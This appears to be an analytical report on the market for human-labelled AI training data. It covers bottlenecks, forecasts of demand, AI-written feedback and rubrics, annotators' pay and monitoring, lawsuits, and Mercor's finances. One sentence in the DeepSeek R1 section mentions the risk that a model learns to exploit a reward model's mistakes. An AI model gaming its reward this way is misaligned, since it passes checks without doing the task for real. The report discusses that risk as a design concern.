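An input is a bottleneck if getting more of it would speed up the whole process more than getting more of anything else. It need not be the most expensive input. A missing $5 part can leave a factory's million-dollar machines idle for weeks.

Epoch AI expected developers to spend more on data than on computing if data became the bottleneck. Developers do not spend that much on data, so by that test it has not become the bottleneck. But the test assumes that developers can quickly turn extra money into useful data. If they can't, they might spend little on data because there is not enough good data to buy.

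Suppliers such as Handshake have expanded very quickly. Developers can get more data by spending more, but the data is not always good. 虎嗅网 describes a 5 million yuan order in China that passed through several layers of subcontractors, leaving the workers with 1.5 to 3 yuan (about 20 to 45 cents) per item. They labelled the first 5% carefully and padded out the rest, so a developer that checked only the first delivery would have found nothing wrong.

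Time is a harder limit. Suppose a developer wants 100,000 rubrics that each take ten hours to write. If specialists work 20 hours a week, writing them all in six weeks would take about 8,300 people, more than a quarter of the 30,000 who work on Mercor's platform each week. If writing guidelines and running a pilot take two weeks, and checking and rework take another two, the order takes ten weeks. Doubling the number of specialists would cut the rubric writing to three weeks, but the whole order would still take seven. If vetting costs $2,000 a person, the extra specialists would add nearly $17 million. The supplier would also need twice as many reviewers at once, but it would need many of the people best qualified to review the rubrics to write them.

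DePue makes a stronger claim, that how fast AI automates the economy depends directly on how fast developers can collect data about it. He believes today's models would be as good at accounting or legal advice as at programming if developers had as much data for those fields. More data would surely help, but legal work would still lack the automatic tests that programming has.

Human data limits how fast models improve in particular fields, especially those where few experts are available and their work is hard to check. There is little evidence that it limits AI progress as a whole. Developers made large gains in programming and mathematics while spending several times more on computing than on people.

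## Whether developers will go on needing human labelling

Developers spend about $10 billion a year on labelled data. Whether they go on spending that much depends on how much of the annotators' work AI can take over and how many examples future models need to learn a new skill.

### An economic model of lasting demand

*No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for lasting demand. In its economic model, most workers produce ordinary goods and services. The rest do human-data work, which includes writing rubrics, auditing AI systems and handling cases that AI can't. This work adds to a stock of AI capability, and a larger stock makes the other workers more productive.

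Some of that capability disappears every year. A new version of a program may break the rubrics written for the old one, users may start asking different questions, or a government may change its tax rates. In the long run, human-data workers replace capability as fast as it disappears. Both kinds of work then pay the same, because otherwise people would switch to the better-paid kind.

The pay for human-data work depends on what a unit of capability is worth, which is the extra output it brings in a year divided by r + δ. The discount rate, r, is there because people value future output less than present output, and δ is the share of capability that disappears each year. The result is a formula for s, the share of all labour that goes into human-data work:

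s = γδ / (γδ + (1 − α)(r + δ))

Here γ is the percentage by which productivity rises when capability rises by 1%, and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital, which leaves 1 − α for labour. Suppose γ is 0.05, so that doubling AI capability makes workers about 3.5% more productive. If a fifth of the capability disappears each year (δ = 0.2), the discount rate r is 5% and a third of output goes to the owners of capital (α = 1/3), then γδ is 0.01 and (1 − α)(r + δ) is 0.167. The share is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.167), or 5.7%.

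Ansari and colleagues calculated the share 200,000 times with values drawn at random from ranges they considered plausible, such as 0.08 to 0.25 for δ and 0.02 to 0.08 for γ. The average was 5.85%, and 80% of the results were between 3.1% and 8.5%. They expect a long-run share of 5–7% and call this conservative. But they chose the ranges for δ and γ by judgement rather than measurement, so the narrow spread of results does not show that the forecast is accurate.

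A 5.7% share of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would be about 200 million people, nearly 5,000 times the 42,000 full-time workers developers' current spending could pay for. Most of the 200 million would not work for suppliers such as Mercor, because the definition includes employees who check AI output inside ordinary companies. The forecast could therefore be right even if developers stopped buying labels.

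Two of the paper's four authors also have a commercial interest in its conclusion. Ansari is founder and chief executive of the supplier micro1, and Esposito is its chief economist. In *Human data will be a $1 trillion/year market*, Ansari (2026) suggests that spending on human data could one day pass $1 trillion a year. One of the estimate's two assumptions is that "self-learning intelligence without human data is impossible at the frontier".

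### What happens if AI can restore its own capability

*No Last Mile* relies on a similar assumption, that only human labour adds to the stock of capability. As long as some capability disappears each year, people in the model must replace it, so demand for their labour lasts. The paper's model provides no evidence for the assumption.

If AI systems could restore part of the lost capability themselves, people would have to restore only the rest, and that remainder would replace δ in the formula. The table below keeps the other values from the example.

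| Capability that people must restore each year | Share of labour in human-data work |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 3.6% |
| 2% | 2.1% |
| 0% | 0% |

If AI did half of the restoring, the share would drop only from 5.7% to 4.8%, because capability that lasts longer is more worth building. If AI did nine-tenths of the restoring, the share would drop to 2.1%, and if AI did all of it, to zero.

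The formula also doesn't include how much capability an hour of human work produces. If better software made annotators twice as productive, the model's economy would end up with twice the capability and the same number of annotators. In practice, a developer might instead decide its chatbot was good enough at tax returns and order less data. Ansari and colleagues allow for this in a longer version of the model, in which people move from fields that AI has mastered to new ones, but the new fields also depend entirely on human labour.

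The argument about change is more convincing than the formula. Laws, software and customers' wishes will keep changing, and AI systems will need to keep up. But developers can give a model a new tax law as soon as the government publishes it. Only people can decide how a company's chatbot should treat angry customers, but they might need to write only a page of instructions rather than thousands of labels.

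### AI feedback in place of human comparisons

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a chatbot to avoid harmful answers using about ten written principles and no human labels for harm. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), took tens of thousands of human labels.

Anthropic's researchers first gave a chatbot harmful requests, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, which it answered. They then told it to criticise its answer according to one of a set of written principles and write a better one, and trained it on the improved answers. The chatbot then wrote pairs of answers, and an AI model chose the one in each pair that better fitted a principle. The researchers used these choices in place of human comparisons of harmfulness to train the reward model. Crowd workers found the resulting chatbot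 less harmful than equally helpful chatbots trained on human labels. But Anthropic still used human comparisons to teach the chatbot to be helpful.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) then compared the two kinds of feedback directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one set of models on human comparisons and another on comparisons by an AI model, and had people judge the results. In the first two rows of the table, the baseline is a model with neither kind of training.

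| Result, as judged by people | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the baseline's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

When people directly compared a model trained on AI labels with one trained on human labels, they preferred each about equally often. The AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as the human ones. Adding AI labels to human labels brought no improvement over human labels alone.

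The AI model that made the comparisons was much larger than the ones it helped to train. A leading developer has no larger model to learn from, so it might not get the same benefit. But Lee and colleagues also tried a labelling model the same size as the one being trained. People preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time, only three percentage points less than with the large model.

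A fairer test spends the same amount on each kind of data. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) assumes that a human comparison costs $1.30, so $13,000 buys 10,000 of them. If AI comparisons cost a tenth as much, the same money buys 100,000. On small budgets, the AI comparisons produced better models in every test. As budgets grew, models trained on human comparisons caught up in general helpfulness but remained behind in writing summaries. These results did not change when the assumed human price varied between $1.00 and $1.60.

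The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends that beginners try AI feedback first, but predicts that larger operations will eventually add human feedback. The largest developers, which buy most of the labelled data, therefore have the most reason to keep paying for human comparisons.

### Problems that software can check

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, learned largely from problems whose answers software could check. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without any human examples of how to reason. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that software rewarded R1-Zero for reaching the right answer and for putting its reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek avoided using a reward model because R1-Zero might have learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

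R1-Zero reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. For the final version, DeepSeek therefore began with thousands of examples of clear, conversational reasoning, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. After a round of automatically checked training, DeepSeek had the model produce many solutions and kept 600,000 with correct answers. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds of work, such as writing, and used reinforcement learning again to bring the model closer to human preferences. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that those 200,000 came from an earlier DeepSeek model's training data or output.

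At the $100 per example that Zhu and Kang assumed for labelling, 600,000 human-written solutions would have cost $60 million. DeepSeek paid for computing instead, but its method still needs problems with known answers. R1 reduced demand for step-by-step solutions in mathematics and programming, but not for rubrics and environments in other fields.

### AI-written rubrics and environments

AI can now write some of those rubrics too. In the HealthBench experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a model trained on doctors' rubrics scored 34.8%. Models trained on AI-written rubrics scored 35.9% if the AI had seen a reference answer while writing them, and 32.0% if it had not. The first two scores are too close to show which rubrics were better, but they suggest that a developer could pay a doctor for a good answer and let AI turn it into a rubric. At $80 an hour, if the answer takes half an hour and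 the rubric ten hours, this would cut the doctor's pay from $840 to $40 per question. Scale AI, where the researchers work, sells rubrics, so it had little reason to want this result.

Handshake, another supplier, has developed a more elaborate method called *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026). An AI model writes five rubrics for a task, and the method keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. The AI then writes deliberately bad answers to find mistakes that the rubric would miss, adds criteria to catch them, and removes criteria that a vague answer could satisfy.

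Handshake's researchers used each rubric to rank eight models' answers to the same question, then compared the order with the one from an expert's rubric. The average agreement was 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This is low, partly because of flaws in the experts' rubrics. The researchers left out a set of chemistry tasks because some of the experts' criteria were vague or inconsistent. They also found that the human-written answers in HealthBench scored poorly on its own rubrics.

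Training on the AI-written rubrics raised a small model's score on new health questions by 20.5%. But Tkachenko and colleagues compared their method only with another automatic one, so the experiment can't show whether doctors' rubrics would have worked better. They advise developers to have experts review and improve every AI-written rubric, which they say still saves an enormous amount of time. Handshake earns money from experts' time, but the advice is reasonable given the score of 0.43.

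Other researchers have found similar weaknesses in AI-written rubrics. They tend to reward general qualities such as clarity and neglect the specialist knowledge a task requires, according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, people revised AI-written rubrics for 200 examples and generally made them stricter, mainly by correcting criteria that were too lenient or vague. The researchers nevertheless considered the rubrics from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 close enough to the human versions to use on a large scale.

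AI now does much of the work of building training environments. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) describes a system in which an AI model invents machine-learning research tasks based on real datasets, tests them and discards the faulty ones, without human annotators. Machine-learning research suits this approach because software can run the experiments.

Building copies of office software still involves people. *Fara-1.5* (2026) recorded people using a program and had a coding agent build a copy that behaved the same way, which usually took three to five rounds of corrections. It built six environments this way, including an email program and a calendar, and also gave the AI a few human-written tasks to imitate. For *MintAct* (2026), coding agents built the basic environments with human help, and people checked their quality. The agents then generated more environments and tasks automatically, and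 an AI judge decided whether a model had completed each task. The developers could run thousands of these environments at once.

If such methods spread, engineers who build website copies by hand will probably lose work sooner than the specialists who know what a good financial report looks like. A supplier that now charges $300,000 for a copy of Slack would struggle to sell it if a developer's own agents could build one in a few days.

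### Whether each new skill needs its own data

Demand would also fall if AI learned more like people do. It might need far fewer examples of each skill, which researchers call better sample efficiency. It might also generalise better, so that training in one field would help it in others. A model that had learned accounting could then work out much of tax law without thousands of tax rubrics.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, sees little sign of progress on sample efficiency. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as much and possibly a million times.

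Patel also argues that larger models can't close this gap. In the standard formula for predicting a language model's error, one part shrinks as the model gets larger and another shrinks as the training data grows. An infinitely large model would remove only the first part. He calculates that such a model could match an ordinary one while using about a tenth of the data, still thousands of times more than a person needs.

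Most of those tokens are scraped text, so the comparison is weak evidence about labelled data. Patel's other evidence is more relevant to suppliers. Mercor and Surge advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic company filings. He estimates that each such skill takes at least hundreds of experts, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. Developers can afford this because a model that learns a skill once can use it in billions of conversations.

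Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Dzieza and Field that reinforcement learning has a "limited generalization radius", so developers have to pay for data on everything they want a model to do well. He profits if customers believe this. Daniel Kang, who wrote the comparison of data and computing costs with Zhu, has less to gain. He told them that if developers were right about where AI is heading, their need for human data would fall as models improved. So far, spending has risen instead. Kang expects companies to buy new data for each task they automate and again whenever the work changes, much as *No Last Mile* predicts.

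Suppliers' sales kept rising in 2026. Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year, for example, was 70% higher than a year earlier, according to 茄子. But sales can rise even if models need less data per skill than before. Suppose a developer buys 10,000 examples for each of 100 skills at $100 per example, spending $100 million. A few years later it buys only 2,000 examples per skill, but for 1,000 skills and at $500 per example. Its spending has grown tenfold even though each skill needs 80% fewer examples. Wang predicted in 2021 that cheaper training would raise total demand for labels, a prediction that relied on similar growth in the number of uses. Such growth can't continue forever, because developers will eventually run out of valuable new skills to teach.

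### Forethought's case for a sudden fall in demand

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, accepts that current models learn inefficiently and generalise poorly. Forethought expects AI to solve this problem itself. In its scenario, AI becomes as good as people at AI research and then improves AI software faster and faster, without needing more chips. One improvement would be a method of learning that needs no more examples than a person does.

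Forethought argues that a learning method developed by AI inside a data centre could also work outside it, because learning methods generalise more widely than trained models. A program trained to play chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero, a learning method from Google DeepMind, mastered both games by training on each. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was meant for text but also works for images and sound.

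If AI could learn from data as efficiently as humans do, developers could quickly collect what it needs to learn a job. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would provide more than 300 years of experience. They would be doing their normal work, so this could cost much less than paying experts to write rubrics. Suppliers might get a few large orders for recordings and then very little business. Employers might refuse to share their data, but Forethought expects competition to make refusing hard. It guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the period of rapid improvement.

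Experts would also become less useful as teachers. Developers now improve their data by having people write down what they know. Once a model is better than the best lawyers, lawyers' example answers would make it worse. AI would then have to produce better examples by thinking longer or setting itself harder problems. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it.

The argument depends on AI learning to do AI research despite its current weaknesses. Forethought admits that a shortage of data could significantly delay this step. If models continue to generalise poorly, developers may need environments for most parts of a researcher's job, such as choosing which experiments to run. Demand for human data could therefore rise sharply before it falls. Patel agrees that developers plan to have automated researchers solve models' poor sample efficiency, but leaves open whether they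 can.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful figure would be what developers spend on data per unit of capability gained. Suppose a developer spends $20 million on legal data and its model gains 10 points on a private test of new legal tasks, at a cost of $2 million per point. If it later spends $20 million on architecture data and gains 20 points from the same starting score, the cost per point has halved. The developer would need ablations to separate the effect of the data from that of extra computing. Some developers probably have such figures already. 硅星人Pro reports that Chinese developers have started to calculate the return on the data they buy.

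Developers could also measure generalisation directly, by training a model on accounting alone and testing it on tax law and auditing. If the model improved nearly as much in those fields as in accounting, suppliers could expect fewer orders for data in each new field.

Another useful measure is how many hours of human work go into each rubric or task that a developer accepts. A fall from ten hours to one would mean that AI was doing most of the work, even if the supplier still called the product expert data. Demand for experts could then fall even as developers bought more rubrics.

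To test the argument in *No Last Mile*, researchers would need to know how much human work goes into keeping old skills up to date. Ansari and colleagues suggest tracking how often rubrics stop working after a new model or a rule change, and micro1 could start with its own records. If most orders are for new skills and few are for repairs, demand for human labelling will depend on how many skills are left to teach. Demand would last longer if people spent much of their time repairing old rubrics and AI could not do those repairs.

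A fall in one supplier's sales would be weak evidence that developers need less human labelling, since Appen's sales collapsed while Scale's were growing. The evidence would be much stronger if total spending fell while models kept improving at law, consulting and other work that software can't check. In 2026, models improved and spending rose, so developers still need annotators for now, though perhaps fewer for each skill.

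## What experts are paid and what their suppliers keep

Mercor kept about 33 cents of each dollar developers paid it in the second quarter of 2026, and almost all the rest went to the contractors who did the work. In 2025 it had kept 27 cents, according to 茄子. Mercor pays for its own staff, offices and computing out of that share. Annotators at other suppliers have received very different shares of the price and hourly pay.

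### Hourly pay in poor and rich countries

In late 2021 OpenAI hired Sama to label violent and sexual text, which it needed to train a filter for its chatbot. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, and that the annotators in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2, or 11% to 16% of that price. Sama replied that the $12.50 also had to cover its buildings, team leaders and quality checkers.

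Scale's platform Remotasks paid annotators in the Philippines by the task, so their hourly pay depended on how fast they worked and whether Scale accepted the result. The Washington Post interviewed 36 of them in 2023, and 34 said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments. Many said they often earned less than the local minimum wage, which was $6 to $10 a day. Scale said payment problems were rare. According to Contrary Research, Surge's competitors usually pay annotators in poorer countries $5 an hour, at least two and a half times what Sama's annotators took home.

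Annotators in rich countries earn much more. Suppliers' advertised rates in the table below are a less reliable guide to earnings than the other rates, because an advertisement doesn't show how many people get the work. The advertised rates for Scale and Mercor come from *Scale AI lost its focus on product, says Mercor's CEO*.

| Annotators | Date | Pay per hour | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
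| Sama, Kenya | 2021–22 | $1.32–2 | Received |
| Scale, generalists | 2025 | $15–30 | Advertised |
| Mercor, tagging Instagram videos | November 2025 | $21, then $16 | Received |
| Surge, mostly rating chatbot answers | 2025 | About $30 | Reported typical pay |
| Scale, science and engineering experts | 2025 | $30–50 | Advertised |
| Mercor, generalists | 2025 | About $45 | Advertised |
| Surge, generalists | August 2026 | $25–50 | Advertised |
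| Mercor, all contractors | October 2025 | $85 | Reported average |
| Mercor, science and engineering experts | 2025 | $90–110 | Advertised |
| Surge, specialists | August 2026 | $75–150 | Advertised |

A few people earn far more than this. Contrary Research's profile of Mercor mentions specialists on $200 an hour, and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) is about the very top of the market. According to Business Insider, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in September 2025 that his company paid $95 an hour on average and that Scale and Surge paid about $30. The $85 average a month later is slightly lower, but nearly three times the figure he gave for his rivals.

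Contractors can have a high hourly rate and still earn little. In October 2025 Mercor paid out more than $1.5 million a day to over 30,000 contractors, according to Contrary Research. Paying that much every day of the year would exceed Mercor's entire revenue at the time, so the figure probably refers to working days. That would be about $7.5 million a week, or an average of $250 per contractor, which is about three hours of work at $85 an hour. Some contractors work full time and many do almost nothing in a given week, so few are likely to earn close to the average.

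### AI interviews and monitoring software

*You Could Be Next* (2026), Dzieza's article for The Verge and New York magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 annotators. They included screenwriters, a graphic designer and a lawyer, and several believed they had already lost their previous jobs to AI. Most asked Dzieza not to use their real names because they feared losing work.

Applicants to Mercor first talk on camera for 20 minutes to an AI interviewer, which has read their CV and asks follow-up questions. They can retake the interview up to three times, and Mercor reuses a good result for other projects. Those it selects then prove their identity, go through a background check, and sign a contract and a confidentiality agreement. Katya, the writer whose first project ended within days, also had to install monitoring software on her own computer.

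An AI interview costs Mercor very little, so it has no reason to limit how many people it interviews. Katya applied for dozens of projects and got three, which Dzieza says is not unusual. Mercor also pays people several hundred dollars for referring others. There are many applicants partly because graduates have had trouble finding ordinary jobs. In August 2025 Handshake listed 16% fewer jobs than a year earlier, and each received 26% more applications.

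The monitoring program, Insightful, records what contractors do on their computers while on the clock. Mercor can deduct time that the program classes as unproductive, and if contractors stop typing for a few minutes, the program prompts them to confirm that they are working. Suppliers say they need such software to count hours accurately and to catch annotators who use AI, but it can also encourage annotators to use AI. After the target time for a task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, one retail expert switched Insightful off and asked chatbots to help her write the task.

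Others worked without pay to meet their targets. Chris, who used to write for reality television, stopped the clock while he read instructions and when a task ran over time. Suppose a contractor on $45 an hour spends five hours on a task but records three and a half. The contractor earns $157.50, or $31.50 for each hour worked. Mercor's records and average would still use the $45 rate.

Scale also monitors annotators on Outlier, its platform for language-model work, which recruits in Europe as well as America. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man in Brighton who saw an advertisement for Outlier in December 2024, when he wanted extra money before starting a PhD in literature. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier in France, Italy,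 the Netherlands and Austria on October 27, 2026. In them, noyb questions whether Scale has legal grounds for its screen monitoring and identity checks. Scale rejected the complaints the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators have not found that Scale broke the law.

### Why projects stop and pay falls

Annotators at several companies described work that started and stopped without warning. On Surge's platform, Data Annotation, people often learn they have lost their work only when they log in and find no tasks, which they call "the dash of death". One Texan, who trained voice models to answer with the right emotion, found that the support button no longer worked either.

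Much of this comes from how developers buy data. A developer whose model is weak at chemistry orders a batch of data from a supplier, then pauses the project while it tests how the batch affected the model. It may then want only organic chemists, or switch to biology. A senior employee at one large supplier told Dzieza that developers share little information with suppliers, who therefore can't tell annotators much. Since contractors cost nothing while they wait, a supplier may as well keep many available.

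Changes to an order can also push pay down. Suppose a supplier quotes $1,200 for a rubric, expecting to pay a specialist $80 an hour for ten hours and keep $400. If the developer's new instructions add two hours, the specialist's pay rises to $960 and the supplier keeps only $240. To keep $400 without raising the price, the supplier has to cut pay to about $67 an hour or insist that people still finish in ten hours. Nearly all the annotators Dzieza interviewed said that, as a project went on, pay fell or they had less time for harder tasks. Katya's third project paid $8 an hour less than her first for more difficult work.

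On a Mercor project for Meta, about 5,000 people tagged what appeared in Instagram videos for $21 an hour. In November 2025 Mercor told them that the project was ending because its scope had changed, then invited them to a new one, Nova, which paid $16 an hour. Lindsay, a graphic designer in her fifties, found that the job was exactly the same. The new rate was below California's minimum wage, which does not apply to contractors. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively hire in states where the minimum wage was higher than $16, but that people there already on the project could continue.

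If those 5,000 people each worked 20 hours a week, the cut saved $500,000 a week. It is unclear whether Meta negotiated a lower price or Mercor kept the difference.

Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complainants had expected something more like a full-time job. Unhappy workers are more likely to talk to a journalist, so his interviews can't show how common each problem is. Some of his interviewees did well, including a playwright who made $10,000 a month, and early recruits said Mercor had treated them well. But the cut to $16 affected thousands of people at once, and the fact that projects can pause or end does not explain why the same job resumed at 24% lower pay.

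Annotators have little power to bargain over such cuts. Their contracts forbid them to say whose model they trained or to describe the work in detail, so they can't show a rival supplier what they have done. Matthew McMullen, who has worked in the industry since the self-driving boom, told Dzieza that this secrecy helps developers keep pay down.

### The lawsuits over contractor status

Annotators in California have sued Surge, Scale and Mercor, arguing that they are employees rather than contractors. Contractors in the United States have no right to overtime pay, paid leave or unemployment benefits. California makes it harder than most states to classify a worker as a contractor. A company generally has to show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside the company's usual business, and has an independent trade in that kind of work.

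Suppliers may find this difficult. A lawyer who writes rubrics has an independent trade, but that trade is law, not annotation. The plaintiffs describe annotation as a new kind of work that people learn from the supplier and can do only on its platform, under its "extraordinary control". Monitoring software and time limits support that argument. The suppliers' best reply is that people can turn down projects and work for several competitors, as many do.

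The Clarkson Law Firm filed the suit against Surge in San Francisco in May 2025. It claims millions of dollars in unpaid wages and names the company's founder, Edwin Chen, as a defendant. Surge calls the case "without merit" and was still fighting it in August 2026, according to Contrary Research.

Scale faced similar claims, and Dzieza reported in March 2026 that it was settling. He gave no terms.

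Annotators filed three class actions against Mercor in the six months before Dzieza's article. In one from October 2025, which also names OpenAI, they claim unpaid overtime and missed meal breaks, object to monitoring software on their own computers, and seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. According to another, filed in December, a man accepted a project and then found that he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts or risk losing access to the platform. Dzieza mentions no ruling or settlement in the cases. Hagberg's statement about project work answers the complaints in general rather than these claims.

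### How Surge, Mercor, Handshake and Turing grew

All the large suppliers rely on contractors, but they found them, and their customers, in different ways.

Chen started Surge in 2020 with a couple of million dollars of his savings. He had worked at Google, Facebook and Twitter, where suppliers sent him badly labelled data from people who lacked the right background. Dzieza and Field report that he calls such suppliers "body shops". Surge recruited more selectively than Scale, paid more and checked the work with hidden tests, manual review and software that looks for poor performance. It charges 1.5 to 10 times as much as its competitors and pitches directly to the researchers who will use the data. Its contract with Google began with a two-hour phone call to one researcher and grew to more than $100 million a year.

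A developer can save money by paying such prices if bad data is expensive to use. Suppose one supplier sells tasks for $200 each and 30% are faulty, while another charges $400 and 5% are faulty. If the developer also spends $2,400 on computing for each task, as Mechanize estimates, each sound task costs it about $3,700 from the cheaper supplier and $2,950 from the more expensive one. Without the computing cost, a sound task would cost $286 from the cheaper supplier and $421 from the other.

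Surge made a profit almost from the start and has taken no money from outside investors. In 2024 it had 250 staff and $1.2 billion of revenue, or $4.8 million per employee. Scale had about four times as many staff and less revenue. Surge has never published its gross margin, but a margin of one third would have left it $1.6 million per employee for salaries and other bills, which would explain why it didn't need investors.

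Mercor began in 2023 as an agency for software engineers. Foody and two school friends, all 19, matched engineers in India with American start-ups. Their first client paid $500 a week for an engineer, and Mercor kept about 30%. They soon automated the interviews. When Scale asked for 1,200 engineers in early 2024, Mercor supplied them, but the engineers complained that Scale's platform was badly run and that pay was missing. Foody decided to sell to AI developers directly. Within a couple of months Mercor was working with a leading AI developer, according to Quinn in *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*, a profile that one of Mercor's investors published.

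Handshake already had a large pool of potential annotators when it began selling data in early 2025. It had run a job site for students since 2014, and about 1,500 universities and 18 million students and graduates used it. Demand tripled overnight that June, when developers left Scale after Meta bought its stake in the company. Chief executive Garrett Lord says his rivals spend thousands of dollars on finding physicists who are already on his site. Handshake's revenue from AI training passed a run rate of $150 million in November 2025 and was $550 million in January 2026, according to Dzieza and Field and The Information. The January figure is gross, so it includes the money that goes to annotators. If the November figure excludes that money, revenue grew much less over those two months than it appears.

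Turing was also an agency for software engineers until OpenAI asked it in 2022 to help train a model to write code. It has a pool of more than three million developers. Micro1, another recruiter, moved into data labelling later. Even Invisible Technologies, which had sold the services of personal assistants, found that AI developers wanted to hire its workers.

| Supplier | Started as | Revenue | Raised from investors by August 2026 |
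|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | Labelling company, 2020 | $1.2 billion in 2024 | Nothing |
| Mercor | Agency for engineers, 2023 | $2 billion run rate, June 2026 | $483 million |
| Handshake | Student job site, 2014 | About $1 billion run rate, 2026 | $434 million |
| Micro1 | Agency for engineers, 2022 | $500 million run rate, August 2026 | $42 million |
| Turing | Agency for engineers, 2018 | About $300 million a year | $270 million |

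Micro1's growth on $42 million suggests that a recruiter doesn't need much capital to enter this business. It also makes it harder to see why Mercor could keep a larger share of each dollar than an ordinary staffing agency does.

### Mercor's accounts

Mercor had $614 million of gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information. (茄子's summary wrongly compares this with the first half of 2025.) The 2025 total was therefore about $361 million. Two years earlier, it was $10 million, according to Hornstein's *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear*.

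Mercor passes about two-thirds of its gross revenue on to its contractors, so the amount it keeps is a better measure of its size. Sacra puts the contractors' share at 60% to 70%. Contrary Research reports that in early 2024 Mercor charged clients about 35% on top of contractors' pay. At that rate, a client would pay $114.75 an hour for a contractor who earns $85, and Mercor would keep $29.75, or 26%, which is close to its 27% margin in 2025.

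The table below is based on an assumed margin of between 27% (the year before) and 33% (the second quarter) for the first half of 2026.

| Period | Gross revenue | Share kept | Amount kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $361 million | 27% | $98 million |
| First half of 2026 | $614 million | 27–33% | $166–203 million |
| June 2026, multiplied by twelve | $2 billion | 33% | $660 million |

In November 2026 investors valued Mercor at $20 billion. That is 10 times June's gross run rate but 30 times the $660 million that Mercor would keep in a year at that rate. June brought in $167 million, well above the $89 million average for the other five months of the first half. If the second half of 2026 only matched the first, the valuation would be between 49 and 60 times what Mercor kept during the year.

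Investors expected much more growth than that. Mercor told them in the summer that its run rate would reach $2.8 billion by the end of 2026. At a margin of 33% it would then keep $924 million a year, and the valuation would be 22 times that.

Mercor also has to cover its other expenses from what it keeps. Foody writes that it spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. Sacra counts more than 400 full-time employees. If they earn $200,000 on average, salaries cost $80 million a year and running AI models costs $240 million, which together is about half of the $660 million. The share would be smaller if Mercor already counts some of its AI spending as a direct cost of delivery. Mercor does seem able to make money, since it reported a $6 million profit for the first half of 2025, when it was much smaller.

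Some of the $750 million that investors paid in November went to employees who sold shares, and Mercor has not disclosed how much, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026). Nvidia, Salesforce and Zoom took part in the round, and Mercor named no lead investor.

### How Mercor hopes to keep more of each dollar

Mercor forecasts a gross margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. At 56%, contractor pay and other direct costs would account for 44 cents of each dollar of revenue instead of 67. At a run rate of $2.8 billion and a 46% margin, Mercor would keep about $1.3 billion a year after direct costs, and a $20 billion valuation would be roughly 16 times that. The valuation therefore depends on higher margins as well as more sales.

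Automation is one way for a supplier to raise its margin. If AI drafts a rubric and a specialist needs four hours to correct it instead of ten to write it, the specialist's pay per rubric falls from $800 to $320. At a price of $1,200, the supplier's margin would rise from 33% to 73%, before the cost of the AI. But developers also know how to use AI, and they would soon ask for a discount. If competition pushed the price down to $480, the margin would return to 33% and the supplier would keep $160 per rubric instead of $400.

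Training environments offer a better chance of higher margins, because a supplier can sell the same software more than once. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which had spent two years building copies of hundreds of business programs, including spreadsheets and Salesforce, for AI agents to practise on. Mercor was already a customer, and now nobody else can buy from Deeptune, according to Quinn. Foody had invested his own money in Deeptune before his company bought it. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) treats this as a possible conflict of interest.

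Suppose a supplier spends $200,000 building a copy of a program and charges each customer $150,000 for it. With one customer the supplier loses money. With two it earns a margin of 33%, and with three, 56%, the level Mercor hopes to reach by 2030. But each customer will want new tasks for its copy, which specialists have to write. Moving into software can also raise the gross margin without raising profits, because companies often count the pay of engineers who build software as a research expense rather than a direct cost of delivery.

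Selling ready-made data, which Mercor now advertises on its website, to several customers would raise the margin too.

Mercor wants to sell to ordinary companies, which might reduce its dependence on a few AI developers. Its material for investors lists Citi, the investment firm Blue Owl and the financial software company Ramp as customers. Under this plan, a bank would take a freely available model, test it on its own work and pay Mercor for the tests and further training. Jai Das, whose firm Sapphire Ventures invested in the November round, told Riley he expects such demand to grow as open models improve.

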